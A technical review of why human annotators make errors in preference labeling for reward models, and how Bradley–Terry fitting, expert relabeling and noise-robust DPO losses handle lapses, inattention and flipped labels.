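Errors on easy trials may also be deliberate. According to *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, an observer who isn't sure what each choice will earn sometimes picks the one that seems worse in order to find out. The researchers trained rats to judge whether a series of clicks, flashes or both was fast or slow. The rats earned water at the right port for fast series and at the left port for slow ones.

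The main test was to change the reward on one side. A rat that isn't paying attention doesn't know whether the series is fast or slow, so if the reward on the right is larger, it should go right more often on every kind of trial. Right is the correct side for fast series, so the rat would make fewer errors on those and more on slow ones. A rat that is exploring knows when a series is slow and has no new reason to go right on those trials, so only its errors on fast series should change.

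The results matched what exploration would predict. When the reward on the right was 1.5 times as large, three rats made fewer errors on the fastest series and no more than before on the slowest. When it was 1.5 times smaller, three other rats made more errors on the fastest series only. The same happened with five rats when going left on a fast series earned a reward half the time. On occasional trials where a light showed which port had the water, the rats whose reward size had changed were almost always right, so they had not simply come to favor the port with the larger reward.

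Another test held attention constant. Some trials combined clicks with flashes at the same rate, and others combined them with flashes at an uninformative rate close to the boundary between fast and slow. A rat couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart without attending to them, so inattention should have caused lapses equally often on both. The rats lapsed more often when the flashes were uninformative.

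These tests are good evidence against simple inattention in rats working for water. They don't rule out runs of lapses, and Ashwood and colleagues suggest that the disengaged states they identified could reflect exploration.

Exploration of this kind makes little sense for annotators who get no feedback, because deliberately picking the worse answer teaches them nothing about the value of that choice. It is more plausible in training rounds where annotators learn whether they were right, or in a chatbot that continues the conversation from whichever answer the user picks. Annotators could also test how little effort they can get away with by clicking through a few comparisons and waiting for a warning. The resulting labels would be ordinary lapses, even though the annotators had a reason for them.

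### Fatigue in labeling

Annotators' work can get worse over time, but the published evidence is mixed. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement (κ) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 tweets to 1.7–1.9, which Abdulmumin and colleagues take as a sign of inattentive labeling.

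The longer runs are weak evidence. Given this dataset's mix of labels, a random order would produce runs averaging about 1.6, so a small change in the mix could explain the increase. The students also got faster, from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but speed didn't predict agreement. The best predictor was how close together in time the three students labeled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when they labeled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues point out that the later batches, which the students spread over more days, coincided with tests and deadlines. Students who labeled a tweet within a minute of each other may also have been sitting together and discussing it.

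*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) found hardly any decline in accuracy among MTurk workers who had completed at least 100 image tasks. Over weeks or months, accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing images, from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers about them, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking other people's answers. A worker's first five tasks predicted the accuracy of their last tenth to within 3.4 percentage points on average. However, these workers could stop whenever they were tired, and those who disliked the work had probably left before their hundredth task. Hata and colleagues also measured time as a share of each worker's whole career on the task, so they could have missed a decline at the end of every session.

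Some changes over time are unrelated to attention. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) reports that people speed up over roughly the first 25 tweets, presumably as they learn the task. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labeled a rhetorical figure in research papers, and one of them called it annoying in 5.6% of the most recent examples in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch, and the batches were labeled on different days, so this person probably changed their standard between batches.

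None of these studies involved preference labels, and nobody seems to have measured how fatigue affects them.

### When strain changes what annotators prefer

An annotator's state may change their preferences even if they keep reading. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, an audit framework from September 2026, proposes that people who work under sustained strain, for instance with distressing material, come to favor responses that validate the user's feelings at once and without conditions. In state s, the probability of a choice is

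P(A over B, in state s) = σ(reward of A in state s − reward of B in state s)

This resembles a GLM-HMM whose states differ in reward instead of lapse rate. If all the strained annotators shift the same way, collecting more labels doesn't cancel the effect. Suppose people make 20% of the labels under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response. The overall share choosing it then rises by 3 points. If the two responses would otherwise have split the votes evenly, the fitted reward gap between them becomes 0.12.

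These numbers are illustrative. The framework makes five predictions and describes an audit, but includes no tests on data. The evidence that annotators suffer strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labeling, not from preference comparisons.

The central prediction is that the longer annotators are exposed to distressing material, the more they prefer validating responses. Testing it requires companies' private records. The other four predictions concern the trained models, and outsiders could test them with prompts about subjects such as grief or loneliness. But a model might be warm because its developer wanted it to be, so these tests can't show that strained annotators caused the warmth. The planned pilot would compare three versions of one open model and test only whether the proposed measures of validating language are reliable.

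Following the framework, a company with the right records could look for the effect now by comparing labels with the share of sensitive prompts an annotator has recently seen, the length of the session and the gaps between judgments. Stable preferences, after controlling for topic, model version and changes in the instructions, would be evidence against the hypothesis.

### What to record and how to arrange the work

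Organizers should record who made each label, its position in the session, which side each output was on, when the comparison appeared, and when the annotator clicked. Timestamps without annotator identities aren't enough, because labels from people working at the same time can't be separated into sessions. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) also recommends recording mouse movements to study fatigue.

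Each annotator should get the comparisons in a different random order. This prevents a run of difficult or disputed questions from looking like inattention, and a change in standards from affecting one topic more than another. Gold questions and hidden repeats should be spread throughout the session, because if they all come at the start, they measure attention only when annotators are freshest.

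Limiting session length is a sensible precaution, but the evidence doesn't establish where the limit should be. An organizer can find out by randomly assigning annotators to shorter or longer sessions and comparing their errors on gold questions near the end. If the lapse rate is 5% in one group and 20% in the other, about 80 gold answers from each group would make the difference twice its standard error. Twenty annotators per group, answering four questions each, would provide these.

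## When attention depends on the comparison

An annotator who is rested and passes every gold question can still miss a difference that takes work to find. Suppose annotators compare two short programs for renaming photos. Both look tidy, but one deletes a photo whenever two were taken on the same day. Anyone who ran both programs would strongly prefer the safe one, but most annotators only read the code and don't notice the fault, so their choices split almost evenly. A lapse rate that varies only by person or by moment can't describe this. Gold questions can't reveal it either, because organizers choose ones with obvious answers.

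Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, lets attention vary from one comparison to the next. The model uses log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), which are 0 for a probability of 50% and 1 for a probability of 73%. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the reward gap, Δ. In Xing's model,

log-odds of A over B = η + βΔ

Here Δ is the gap an annotator would see after checking everything that matters. The attention multiplier β works like annotator sensitivity, but it depends on the comparison and is close to zero when the difference is hard to notice. The default η is a bias toward one output for reasons unrelated to Δ, such as its position or format.

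### Close comparisons and hidden differences

A comparison can be hard because the outputs are about equally good, or because the difference between them is hidden.

| Programs compared | True gap | β | Log-odds | Share choosing the better one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Differ only in variable names | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| One deletes photos | 4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 55% |

Bradley–Terry fits a reward gap of 0.2 to each pair, so a policy trained on this reward has little incentive to avoid deleting photos. Xing therefore advises being especially suspicious of even splits when safety is at stake.

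The annotators who missed the fault read both programs, so they haven't lapsed, but the votes look the same as if they had. If 10% of annotators notice the fault and the rest guess, 55% choose the safe program, the same share as if 90% of annotators had lapsed on this one pair.

### Why an annotator might not check

Xing's formula comes from the theory of rational inattention, in which people attend only as much as is worth the effort. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) assumes that the effort of getting information is proportional to how much uncertainty the information removes, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions a person would have to ask. If κ is the effort per unit of information, the best strategy gives log-odds equal to a default plus the payoff difference divided by κ. The attention multiplier is therefore β = 1/κ.

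Suppose one of two answers is better by 4, and the annotator starts with no idea which. They will choose the better one 98% of the time if κ = 1, 73% if κ = 4 and 55% if κ = 20.

The default comes from what the annotator expects before reading. Suppose they know that the longer answer is better 80% of the time. With κ = 2, they choose the longer answer 98% of the time when it is better and 53% of the time when it is worse. If κ is above about 2.9, reading isn't worth the effort, and they always choose the longer answer. An annotator who chooses by length alone may be responding sensibly to the effort and rewards involved.

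In this theory, doubling the payoffs has the same effect as halving the cost of information, so people look harder when more is at stake. But the payoffs are the annotator's own, and someone paid per click loses nothing when a program deletes a stranger's photos. Xing assumes instead that annotators' payoffs reflect the standard the developer wants them to apply. Xing also presents the theory as motivation for the formula, not as a derivation of it. In the theory, the default depends on the cost of information, while Xing lets η and β vary independently.

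### When log-odds stop adding up

If β is the same for every comparison and there are no defaults, inattention does little harm. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model multiplies every reward by β, which preserves the rewards' order and relative sizes.

Some defaults also fit Bradley–Terry perfectly but distort the reward. Suppose each answer has a certain appeal at first glance, and the default is the difference in appeal. Suppose also that A is better by 1, β is 0.5 and B's appeal is higher by 0.8. The log-odds of A over B are then 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so B gets the higher reward even though the votes look normal.

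When β differs between comparisons, usually no set of rewards fits the votes exactly. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A must add up to zero, because each reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Xing proves that rewards can exactly reproduce a set of win rates if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every such cycle. A constant lapse rate also violates this condition when the gaps between rewards are large.

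### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

A developer can fit Bradley–Terry even if the data fail the test, but the resulting order may be wrong. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. B and C are written in the same way, so C's mistake stands out next to B. A uses a different method, so it is hard to compare with either. The table shows the example at one of the sizes Xing solved.

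| Comparison | True gap | β | Log-odds | Share choosing the better answer | Share predicted by Bradley–Terry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but the log-odds around the cycle add up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0 instead of zero. With equal numbers of each comparison, the fitted rewards are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks first. In this case, Bradley–Terry ranks answers by their total wins. A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 64%, because it wins 40% against A and 88% against C, where its advantage is easy to see.

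Collecting more labels with the same proportions of each pair doesn't correct the ranking, but changing the proportions can. If annotators compare A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, the fit ranks A first.

A method that looks for an answer that wins every pairing would also choose A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) calls such an answer a Condorcet winning response and notes that one can exist even when the majorities among other responses form a cycle. But the method helps only if the majorities are right, and a strong default can reverse them.

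In this example, about 18 labels per pair would make the sum of 2.0 twice its standard error. To run the test, a developer therefore has to collect repeated labels on some sets of three answers.

### What choices alone can't reveal

Xing proves that fitting the rewards, attention multipliers and defaults together can't work without further assumptions, because any rewards can explain any win rates. Suppose C is assumed to be the best of the three answers, with rewards of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, and β is fixed at 1. Defaults of 1.4 toward A over B, 2.4 toward A over C and 3.0 toward B over C reproduce the observed 60%, 60% and 88% exactly. A developer can't distinguish this explanation from the true one by using a larger reward model or collecting more labels.

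With defaults ruled out, the majorities show that A is better than B and B is better than C, but not by how much. A gap of 1 with β = 0.4 explains the majority for A over B just as well as a gap of 4 with β = 0.1.

We can't tell from people's choices whether they were inattentive. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017) prove in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that, for a broad class of information costs, the choices of rationally inattentive people match those predicted by some model with noisy utilities, and vice versa.

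Even when β is known, hidden differences take many labels to detect, and if β is zero, no number of labels is enough. When βΔ is small and there is no default, any method needs at least about 3.2/(βΔ)² labels to identify the better output with at most a 5% chance of error. If the gap Δ is 2, that minimum is about 80 labels when β is 0.1 and about 320 when β is 0.05. A simple majority vote would need about 270 and 1,080 labels, respectively.

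Attention that depends on the comparison is a problem for methods that choose to label pairs with even splits. Under Bradley–Terry, labels on these pairs carry the most information about the reward gap. But if the split is even because the difference is hidden, each label is nearly random, and the method collects labels where they are least useful.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. The dataset has 57,477 votes on 64 language models. Xing dropped ties (31% of the votes) and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

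The analysis splits the log-odds into a part that one score per model can reproduce and a remainder that circulates around cycles. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds. Chance would produce some remainder even if one score per model explained everything, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets from the best Bradley–Terry fit. The remainder averaged 2.5% in these datasets and exceeded 3.5% in only 5% of them. The observed 4.2% had a p-value of 0.008.

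The inconsistency is real but small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per vote, close to the 0.0038 bits that Xing's theory predicts from the size of the remainder. After a rough correction for chance, the loss is 0.0013 bits, which corresponds to an error of about 2 percentage points in a pair's win rate. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the p-value rose to 0.06, and with more sparsely compared pairs included, the result was no longer significant.

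A constant lapse rate is an unlikely explanation. For true gaps of 0.9, 0.9 and 1.8, a 10% lapse rate gives log-odds of 0.80, 0.80 and 1.53. The first two sum to 1.60, only 0.07 more than the third. Few pairs in these data have gaps that large.

Differing tastes are a more serious alternative. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives an example from a snack experiment. KitKat beat M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat beat Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the last figure should be higher than 84%. These figures can arise without anyone being inattentive or unsure if 39% of people always prefer Fruit Snacks, most of the rest prefer both chocolates to Fruit Snacks, and most people in both groups prefer KitKat to M&M's. So the 61% need not mean that KitKat and Fruit Snacks are hard to compare.

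Si works out which patterns each explanation allows. Differing tastes can make majorities form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but comparisons that differ in difficulty can't do so by themselves. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) constructs such a cycle from three types of annotator and shows that the reward fitted to their choices depends on which pairs the dataset contains. If each person's choices depend only on how much they like the options, the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A must add up to between 1 and 2. Tastes alone therefore can't explain win rates of 90% for A over B, 90% for B over C and 60% for A over C, because C then beats A 40% of the time and the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2.

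The win rates in Xing's three-answer example add up to 0.60 + 0.88 + 0.40 = 1.88, which is below the limit of 2, so a developer who saw them couldn't tell hidden differences from differing tastes. The Arena votes are even less likely to settle the question. Xing's figures imply a typical win rate of about two in three, and at such rates three models could exceed the limit only if the majorities formed a cycle. In the two experiments that Si reanalyzed, on snacks and on the similarity of images, differing tastes explained the inconsistencies better than differences in difficulty did.

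The Arena votes also combine many kinds of prompts. One model may beat another at coding and lose to it at poetry, which has the same effect as a mixture of tastes. Xing acknowledges that combining prompts and voters could produce the cycles, and calls the result consistent with inattention but not unique evidence for it. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) estimates scores and cycles together, but estimating the cycles better doesn't identify their cause.

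Repeated choices by the same person are better evidence that some comparisons are harder than others. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) had people choose between products with several features, between lotteries, and between payments at different times. People were 15 percentage points more likely to choose inconsistently when a problem was repeated if it had the hardest tradeoffs than if it had the easiest. Shubatt and Yang found that closeness in value and differences between people do not fully explain this gap.

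### Response times and gaze

Xing's second case study uses an experiment in which the true gap is known. Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, showed 25 people two tilted lines and asked which was closer to a target angle. They had no time limit and chose correctly 86% of the time. In Xing's analysis of 31,854 choices, the log-odds rose by an average of 1.14 for each 5-degree step in the gap. Participants' individual increases ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, so with a one-step gap the least sensitive participant would choose correctly 61% of the time and the most sensitive 94%.

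A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which line was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap. They averaged 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps.

Looking at one line for a second longer than the other was also associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as a 5-degree step. People may look longer at the option they already favor, but a second experiment by Tavares and colleagues suggests that gaze can also affect the choice. They got 20 people to look longer at one line without realizing it, and this biased their choices toward that line.

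These results show that sensitivity varies between people, which earlier models already allow for, but not that it varies between comparisons. Xing argues that it will vary between comparisons in preference data because different annotators judge different pairs, but this is different from everyone overlooking the same flaw. Nothing in this experiment was hidden in that way, since anyone who looked at both lines could see the difference.

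This matters because Xing recommends using response times to tell a near-tie from a large gap that annotators failed to detect. In drift-diffusion terms, an annotator who never notices that a program deletes photos gathers evidence as slowly as in a true tie, and takes as long to decide. Response times can reveal a hurried annotator, but they may not distinguish an unnoticed fault from a close call. A record of what annotators read might help. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who reread a response agreed with each other more often, while those who went back and forth between the two responses disagreed more often. Going back and forth suggests that the annotator saw something to weigh, which fits a close call better than an unnoticed fault.

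### Adding information

Ordinary labels can't distinguish a hidden difference from a close call, so a developer has to change how people make the comparison or bring in other evidence. Giving annotators more time is the simplest change, but it may not be enough. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a study in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who spent longer checking AI-generated suggestions were more accurate, but they also changed more entries that were already right.

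Checking aids can help annotators find what they would otherwise miss. A button that runs both photo programs on a test folder would make the difference obvious. A simpler aid is to have annotators mark the passages they like and dislike. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), this took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for a plain choice. When a comparison is nearly even, the information in a label grows with the square of β. Marking passages would therefore make up for the extra time if it raised β by just over 4%, but the timings don't show whether it does.

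An organizer can also use an aid to test whether a difference was hidden, by giving it to a random half of the annotators and comparing the two groups. If 55% choose the safe program without the aid and 90% with it, the difference was hidden. If both groups stay near 55%, the comparison is probably close, or the aid doesn't reveal what matters. The aid must supply evidence, not just an opinion, because a confident recommendation could move the votes by changing what annotators choose by default.

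Another option is to have experts relabel a random subset of the comparisons. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, show how to combine a few expert labels with many ordinary ones. For each comparison, they first predict the expert's label from the ordinary labels and other information. If experts review a comparison with probability ρ, then

corrected label = prediction + (expert label − prediction)/ρ

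for the comparisons they review, and the prediction alone for the rest. Suppose 1,000 pairs of programs have hidden faults, and the prediction is always a 55% chance that an expert would choose the safe program. Experts review a random 100 pairs and choose the safe program in 90. The corrected labels are 5.05 for those 90 pairs, −4.95 for the other 10 and 0.55 for the 900 that nobody reviewed. These numbers make no sense individually, but their average is 0.90, as it should be.

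The correction works even if the predictions are poor, as long as the experts are right and every kind of comparison has some chance of review. Reviewing only the pairs on which annotators disagree would miss faults that every annotator overlooks. In Chew and Williams's experiments, the method had 10–17% less error than expert labels alone when the ordinary labels were informative. The gain would be smaller for differences that are hard to notice, because ordinary labels are then poor predictors of an expert's choice. The gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss is linear in the label, so a developer could use corrected labels to train a reward model, but labels as extreme as 5.05 would make training noisy.

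Experts aren't always a reliable standard. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that two experts who judged the same comparison in MultiPref disagreed 50.1% of the time. Relabeling results can also vary widely. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes two experiments in which researchers relabeled random comparisons from Anthropic-HH. They judged 13 of 100 labels wrong in one and 33 of 100 in the other, a difference too large to be chance. Expert review is most useful for hidden facts that someone can verify, such as whether a program deletes photos.

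A developer can predict attention from features of the comparison. Shubatt and Yang do this for products, lotteries and delayed payments. In their model, a comparison gets easier as the difference in value between the options grows relative to the differences in their features, and it is easiest when one option is better in every respect. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) similarly lets how hard information is to acquire depend on observed features. For chatbot answers, the features could include length, the number of reasoning steps and whether checking a claim requires outside sources.

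Such features can also affect the reward, so a developer can't tell from choices alone how they affect attention. The developer could estimate β on comparisons where experts have established the reward gap, then predict β for the rest. Those predictions would have to be accurate, because the fitted gap is the log-odds divided by β. If 55% of annotators choose the safe program, β = 0.05 implies a gap of 4, but β = 0.1 implies a gap of 2. A small β also magnifies sampling error. With 100 labels and β = 0.05, the standard error of the gap is about 4, as large as the estimated gap. Predicted attention is therefore better for choosing which comparisons to send to experts than for correcting the reward directly.

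## Choosing a loss that tolerates wrong labels

Many developers can't estimate lapse rates for annotators or sessions, because their datasets record only a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected output. They can still use a loss that tolerates wrong labels. Most such losses assume flipped labels instead of lapses, but the two are closely related.

### Treating lapses as flips

If annotators lapse at rate λ and choose by coin toss when they do, they choose A over B with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ), where ε = λ/2. Accidental flips at rate ε give the same probability. A method that corrects for a 5% flip rate therefore also corrects for a 10% lapse rate, and a 50% flip rate is equivalent to guessing on every comparison.

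A loss with one constant flip rate works only for lapses that are unrelated to the content. It can't correct for an annotator who always picks the longer response, because that annotator flips the label only when the shorter one is better.

### Three corrections

As before, z is the model's score for the chosen output minus its score for the rejected one. The plain loss is L(z) = −log σ(z), so L(−z) is the loss for the opposite label.

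The mixture likelihood is the lapse-rate formula written in terms of ε:

mixture loss = −log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)]

Label smoothing counts each label as a vote of 1 − ε for the chosen output and ε for the rejected one:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε)L(z) + εL(−z)

With DPO, this is called conservative DPO, a name that Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell. They show that the smoothed loss is never smaller than the mixture loss, so it is a cautious approximation. They then propose robust DPO, which uses an unbiased loss:

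unbiased loss = [(1 − ε)L(z) − εL(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

This formula differs from smoothing only in the minus sign and the divisor, and its average over label errors equals the plain loss on clean labels. Let z be the score difference for the correct label. With probability 1 − ε, the developer sees that label and computes the formula as written. With probability ε, the developer sees the opposite label and computes it with −z in place of z. Averaging the two cases by their probabilities cancels the L(−z) terms and multiplies L(z) by [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.

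Suppose again that λ = 0.1, so ε = 0.05, and the true reward gap is 4. The better output then receives 93.4% of the labels. With unlimited labels for the pair, each loss settles at a different gap:

- The plain loss fits σ(z) = 0.934, which gives a gap of 2.65.
- Smoothing fits σ(z) = 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.934 = 0.890, which gives 2.10. It has the same effect as flipping another 5% of the labels.
- The mixture likelihood solves 0.05 + 0.9σ(z) = 0.934, so σ(z) = 0.982 and the gap is 4.
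- The unbiased loss fits σ(z) = (0.934 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0.982, which also gives 4.

| True gap | Plain loss | Smoothing | Mixture or unbiased loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.44 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 2.10 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 2.94 | 2.25 | 8.00 |

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues call the mixture loss biased too, because its average value differs from the plain loss on clean labels. However, its minimum is still at the correct gap.

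The three corrections also weight individual labels differently. The next table gives their gradients with ε = 0.05.

| Loss | Label contradicts a gap of 4 | Label agrees with a gap of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Smoothing | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Unbiased | 1.04 | 0.07 |
| Mixture | 0.24 | 0.02 |

Smoothing subtracts ε from the plain loss's gradient on every label, and the unbiased loss adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to it. Only the mixture likelihood gives a label less weight because the model finds it unlikely. The unbiased loss gives a flipped label slightly more influence than the plain loss does, so correct labels have to outweigh it.

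### Why smoothing can still help

Smoothing moves the fitted gap in the wrong direction when labels are unlimited, but most preference datasets have one label per pair. A large model can memorize these labels, and the plain loss keeps falling as the model pushes each chosen output further above the rejected one. The smoothed loss for a single label is lowest at a gap of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and rises if the gap widens further. DPO can still change the model a lot before reaching that gap. With a penalty strength of τ = 0.1, a gap of 2.94 means that training has multiplied the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by about 6 trillion.

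The corrections that are right given unlimited data can be erratic in small samples. Suppose 20 people judge the pair with a true gap of 4. There is a 61% chance that at least 19 of them choose the better output. A 5% flip rate caps expected agreement at 95%, or 19 of 20, so in these cases the mixture and unbiased losses put no upper bound on the estimated gap. The plain loss has this problem only if all 20 agree, which happens 25% of the time. Smoothing gives an estimate of 2.94 if all 20 agree and 2.25 if 19 do, which are both too small but not absurd.

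In published tests, smoothing has helped reward models much more often than it has helped DPO. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews, using labels from a sentiment classifier and flipping 40% of them. Smoothing raised the average sentiment score from 0.78 to 0.87 with a separate reward model, but lowered it from 0.88 to 0.83 with DPO.

### Why the unbiased loss becomes unstable

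The unbiased loss can be read as replacing each label with a corrected one. It uses (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) for the chosen output and −ε/(1 − 2ε) for the rejected one, instead of 1 and 0. These numbers become extreme as ε approaches one half, much like the corrected labels that Chew and Williams calculate from expert reviews. The table also shows how much flips make the loss of a single label vary at a gap of 4, and how many times more labels training needs than with clean data.

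| Flip rate ε | Corrected labels | Standard deviation of the loss | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1.06 and −0.06 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.20 | 1.33 and −0.33 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.40 | 3 and −2 | 9.8 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 5.5 and −4.5 | 20 | 100 |

The last column is 1/(1 − 2ε)², the factor that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derive from an upper bound on robust DPO's error. A different loss can't recover the information lost to label noise. Even with a perfectly chosen likelihood, noise reduces the information in a label on a very close pair by the same factor.

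The unbiased loss also has no minimum for a single label. As the gap grows, the loss falls toward minus infinity, and the size of its gradient never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.06 when ε is 0.05 but 2 when ε is 0.4. Multiplying the loss by 1 − 2ε keeps the gradient from becoming very large, but the loss still has no minimum. At ε = 1/2, the rescaled loss is −z/2, so the gradient is the same size however large the gap already is. A model that can memorize its labels will therefore keep increasing the gaps until training stops.

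### Does robust DPO work?

In the movie-review test, robust DPO scored 0.99 despite the 40% flip rate, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels. The test suited the method because the researchers knew the flip rate, flipped labels independently of their content, and had removed close calls beforehand.

They also tried the human labels in Anthropic-HH, without adding flips. Of four values for ε (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4), 0.1 gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved on the starting model's win rate by 51%, plain DPO by 46% and smoothing by 39%. A flip rate of 0.1 corresponds to a lapse rate of 0.2, which matches the rough upper limit that Yeh and colleagues' review of Anthropic-HH suggests. But 0.1 was the lowest value tried, so a smaller one might have worked better. They also ran smoothing with the value of ε that suited robust DPO.

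Two later papers reached different conclusions about robust DPO on the same dataset. The table gives win rates for versions of Llama-3.2-3B trained with no added label flips and with 40% of labels flipped. These rates are comparable only within a paper, because the papers used different judges and opponents. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the trained model's answers with reference responses. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared them with the starting model's answers.

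| Loss used with DPO | Nishimori and colleagues, none added | 40% added | Wang and colleagues, none added | 40% added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 84.5% | 79.6% | 85.4% | 69.8% |
| Smoothing | 84.3% | 79.7% | 85.3% | 70.9% |
| Unbiased (robust DPO) | 84.4% | 79.7% | 88.0% | 84.4% |
| Sigmoid (symmetric) | 85.8% | 82.1% | – | – |
| Mixture | – | – | 90.8% | 85.6% |

Robust DPO did almost no better than plain DPO in the experiment by Nishimori and colleagues, even though they gave it the true rate of added flips. Without added flips that rate was zero, which makes the two methods identical, so their first column doesn't test robust DPO on human errors. With 40% of labels flipped, plain DPO lost only 5 points in their experiment but 16 in the one by Wang and colleagues, so a correction had less loss to recover. Nishimori and colleagues also trained for only a single pass over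 20,000 comparisons. Early in training, when all scores are close together, each of these losses gives every label nearly the same weight, and the losses differ mainly in the size of the training steps. A correction may matter only once a model has begun to memorize its labels.

### Symmetric losses

Nishimori and colleagues recommend losses that don't require a flip rate. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is the same number K for every z. With flips at rate ε, the average loss is

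(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + ε(K − ℓ(z)) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK

If ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is constant, flipping labels at random at a fixed rate below one half only scales down the expected loss and adds a constant, so the same reward still minimizes it. The sigmoid loss, ℓ(z) = σ(−z), has this property, where z is the reward of the response labeled better minus the reward of the other. When the reward gap is 4, the gradient has a size of only 0.018, whether the label agrees with the gap or contradicts it.

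However, symmetric losses don't learn how much better one output is than another. The sigmoid loss keeps falling as the gap between A's and B's rewards grows, whether 55% or 95% of annotators prefer A. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the fitted reward still ranks outputs correctly if the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's three-answer example, where Bradley–Terry ranks the wrong answer first, the sigmoid loss would put the best answer first. Nishimori and colleagues also prove that a correctly ranked reward leads to a better policy than the starting model. But the improvement might be small, because policy training weighs reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the fitted reward exaggerates a trivial difference, the policy can drift a long way for little real improvement.

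Nishimori and colleagues extend the method to one-sided errors, such as those of annotators who always click left when they lapse. Randomizing which answer appears on the left gives every pair the same flip rate, so the method applies. They also give the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's, whatever their quality. Randomizing the sides doesn't fix this bias, because the flips depend on which model produced each answer. If every label favors GPT-4, no loss can recover the cases where GPT-3.5's answer was better.

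The tests used only artificial label flips. In one test, a model learned from 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits which digit was larger. With 20% of labels flipped, it was right on 86% of new pairs with the sigmoid loss and 74% with the plain loss. With language models, the sigmoid loss beat plain DPO on Anthropic-HH by 1.3 points without added flips and by 2.5 points with 40% of labels flipped. On UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4 rather than people, the gains were 3.0 and 5.2 points.

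### A new name for the mixture likelihood

Wang and colleagues introduce an unbiased reward model loss and an unbiased DPO loss, which share the formula

loss = −log[(e^z + a)/(e^z + 1)], where a = ε/(1 − ε)

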